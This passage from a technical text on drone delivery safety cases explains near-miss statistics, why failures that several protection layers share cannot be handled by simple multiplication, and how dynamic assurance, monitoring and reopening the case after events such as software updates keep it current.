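Near misses are more frequent than collisions and can provide evidence sooner. If one near mid-air collision in ten becomes a real collision, an operator can support a limit of one collision per million hours by showing fewer than one near miss per 100,000 hours, which takes 300,000 hours without a near miss. If the share is one in 100, 30,000 hours would be enough. Weinert and colleagues designed their near-miss volume for drones around a share of one in ten, while SafeTeam uses one in 100 as a typical value for a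 drone and a crewed aircraft. Because this choice changes the hours needed tenfold, the operator has to justify the share it assumes for its own drones and definition of a near miss.

To make rates comparable, operators would have to publish flight hours, crashes, contingency landings and losses of separation, along with the distance below which they count a loss of separation.

### Why the layers cannot simply be multiplied

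Suppose planning leaves one conflict per 1,000 flights in which two drones would collide if neither reacted, and onboard avoidance fails in 3.47% of them. Multiplying the two gives about 35 collisions per million flights. With 15-minute flights, that is 139 per million flight hours, more than five times the 25 allowed by the earlier example based on the BUBBLES limit.

The true figure could be much higher, because the multiplication must use the chance that avoidance fails *in the conflicts that planning missed*. These are more likely than conflicts in general to involve strong wind, a lost link or a wrong position, any of which can also make avoidance harder.

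Suppose a satellite-navigation fault causes some of the conflicts, and the avoidance software, which uses the same faulty positions, fails in 60% of these cases. It still fails in 3.47% of the others.

| Share of conflicts caused by the shared fault | Overall failure rate of avoidance | Collisions per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.47% | 35 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 40 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 91 |
| 50% | 31.7% | 317 |

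The 60% is illustrative, but a fault that caused only one conflict in ten would more than double the collisions. Adding layers that use the same positions would help little.

The 3.47% is also the wrong figure for this fleet. Amazon measured it against crewed aircraft that did not try to avoid the drone. Without the easily avoided balloons, the ratio was about 8%, which would raise the 35 collisions to 80. Two delivery drones that try to avoid each other could do better or worse, depending on whether they coordinate.

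SafeTeam's formula for collisions with crewed aircraft has the right structure. It multiplies the rate at which a drone and an aircraft come too close by the chance that avoidance then fails and the chance that the resulting near miss becomes a collision. SafeTeam's typical values are one in ten for failed avoidance and one in 100 for a near miss becoming a collision. These are round numbers, and an operator would have to check that they hold in its own worst conditions.

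Using different sensors for different layers makes the layers' failures more independent. A camera can detect a neighbouring drone without relying on the position that drone broadcasts, but cameras can also fail together, since fog could blind every drone in a suburb at once.

An operator should therefore list the causes that could defeat several layers of protection at once and estimate each one separately. If, once in 100,000 flights, jamming causes a collision that no layer can prevent, the fleet will average at least ten collisions per million flights, however good its other protections are.

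### Keeping the case up to date

A written safety case describes the fleet as it was when engineers finished the document. A dynamic assurance case connects its assumptions to live data, so the operator learns when part of the argument no longer holds. For example, if the case assumes position errors below 10 metres, software can compare satellite positions with another sensor's readings and increase the spacing between drones when the errors grow.

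Young, Quach and colleagues at NASA proposed such a system in *In-Time Safety Assurance Systems for Emerging Autonomous Flight Operations* (2018). They distinguished two ways aviation reduces risk. Changes to equipment and training take months to decades, while pilots and controllers respond to warnings within seconds to days. The engineers asked whether software could analyse safety data fast enough to help during operations.

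In this concept, an operator checks current risk information before take-off. During the flight, software can monitor risks on the drone, at the ground station and at the service provider. Afterwards, the operator uploads the flight data so that providers can correct their models. The proposal was a preliminary design, initially for surveillance flights, with medical deliveries as a later goal.

Live data can reveal a bad navigation signal in seconds, but a change in the rate of a rare event takes much longer to detect. A site with 200 flights a day and one conflict per 1,000 flights expects six conflicts in 30 days. If the operator investigated whenever it counted 12 or more, it would have a false alarm in about 2% of months. But if the true rate doubled, it would have only about a 54% chance of noticing in any given month.

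Software should be able to tighten limits automatically but not relax them, because one bad hour may be enough reason to move drones apart, while a quiet month is weak evidence that they can fly closer together. A person should approve any relaxation, and the authority should too if the limit is part of the operating approval.

Some events should reopen the case even when the live data look normal.

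| Event | Parts to reopen | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Every branch that uses the changed code | Repeat the affected simulations and tests, then introduce the update on a few drones |
| New operator nearby | Planning, control and collision avoidance | Agree how the two fleets avoid each other, and simulate the combined traffic |
| Accident or loss of separation | Every layer that should have prevented it, and recovery | Find out which assumption was wrong, and check other sites for the same weakness |
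| Busier area or new route | Ground risk, air risk and recovery | Repeat the risk assessment and survey new landing places |

Software updates are the hardest of these to handle, because they can make old operating hours irrelevant. A company with 11 sites and 550 flight hours a day would collect only about 16,500 hours on each version if it updated its drones every month. Even with no accidents, those hours alone could not support a claim that the accident rate is lower than one per 5,500 hours.

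To keep counting flight hours from before a software update, the operator has to show that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. One way is to replay recorded sensor data through both versions and compare the commands they produce. The recordings must include difficult conditions, because replaying dry-weather flights would not have revealed the lidar fault behind Amazon's Oregon crashes.
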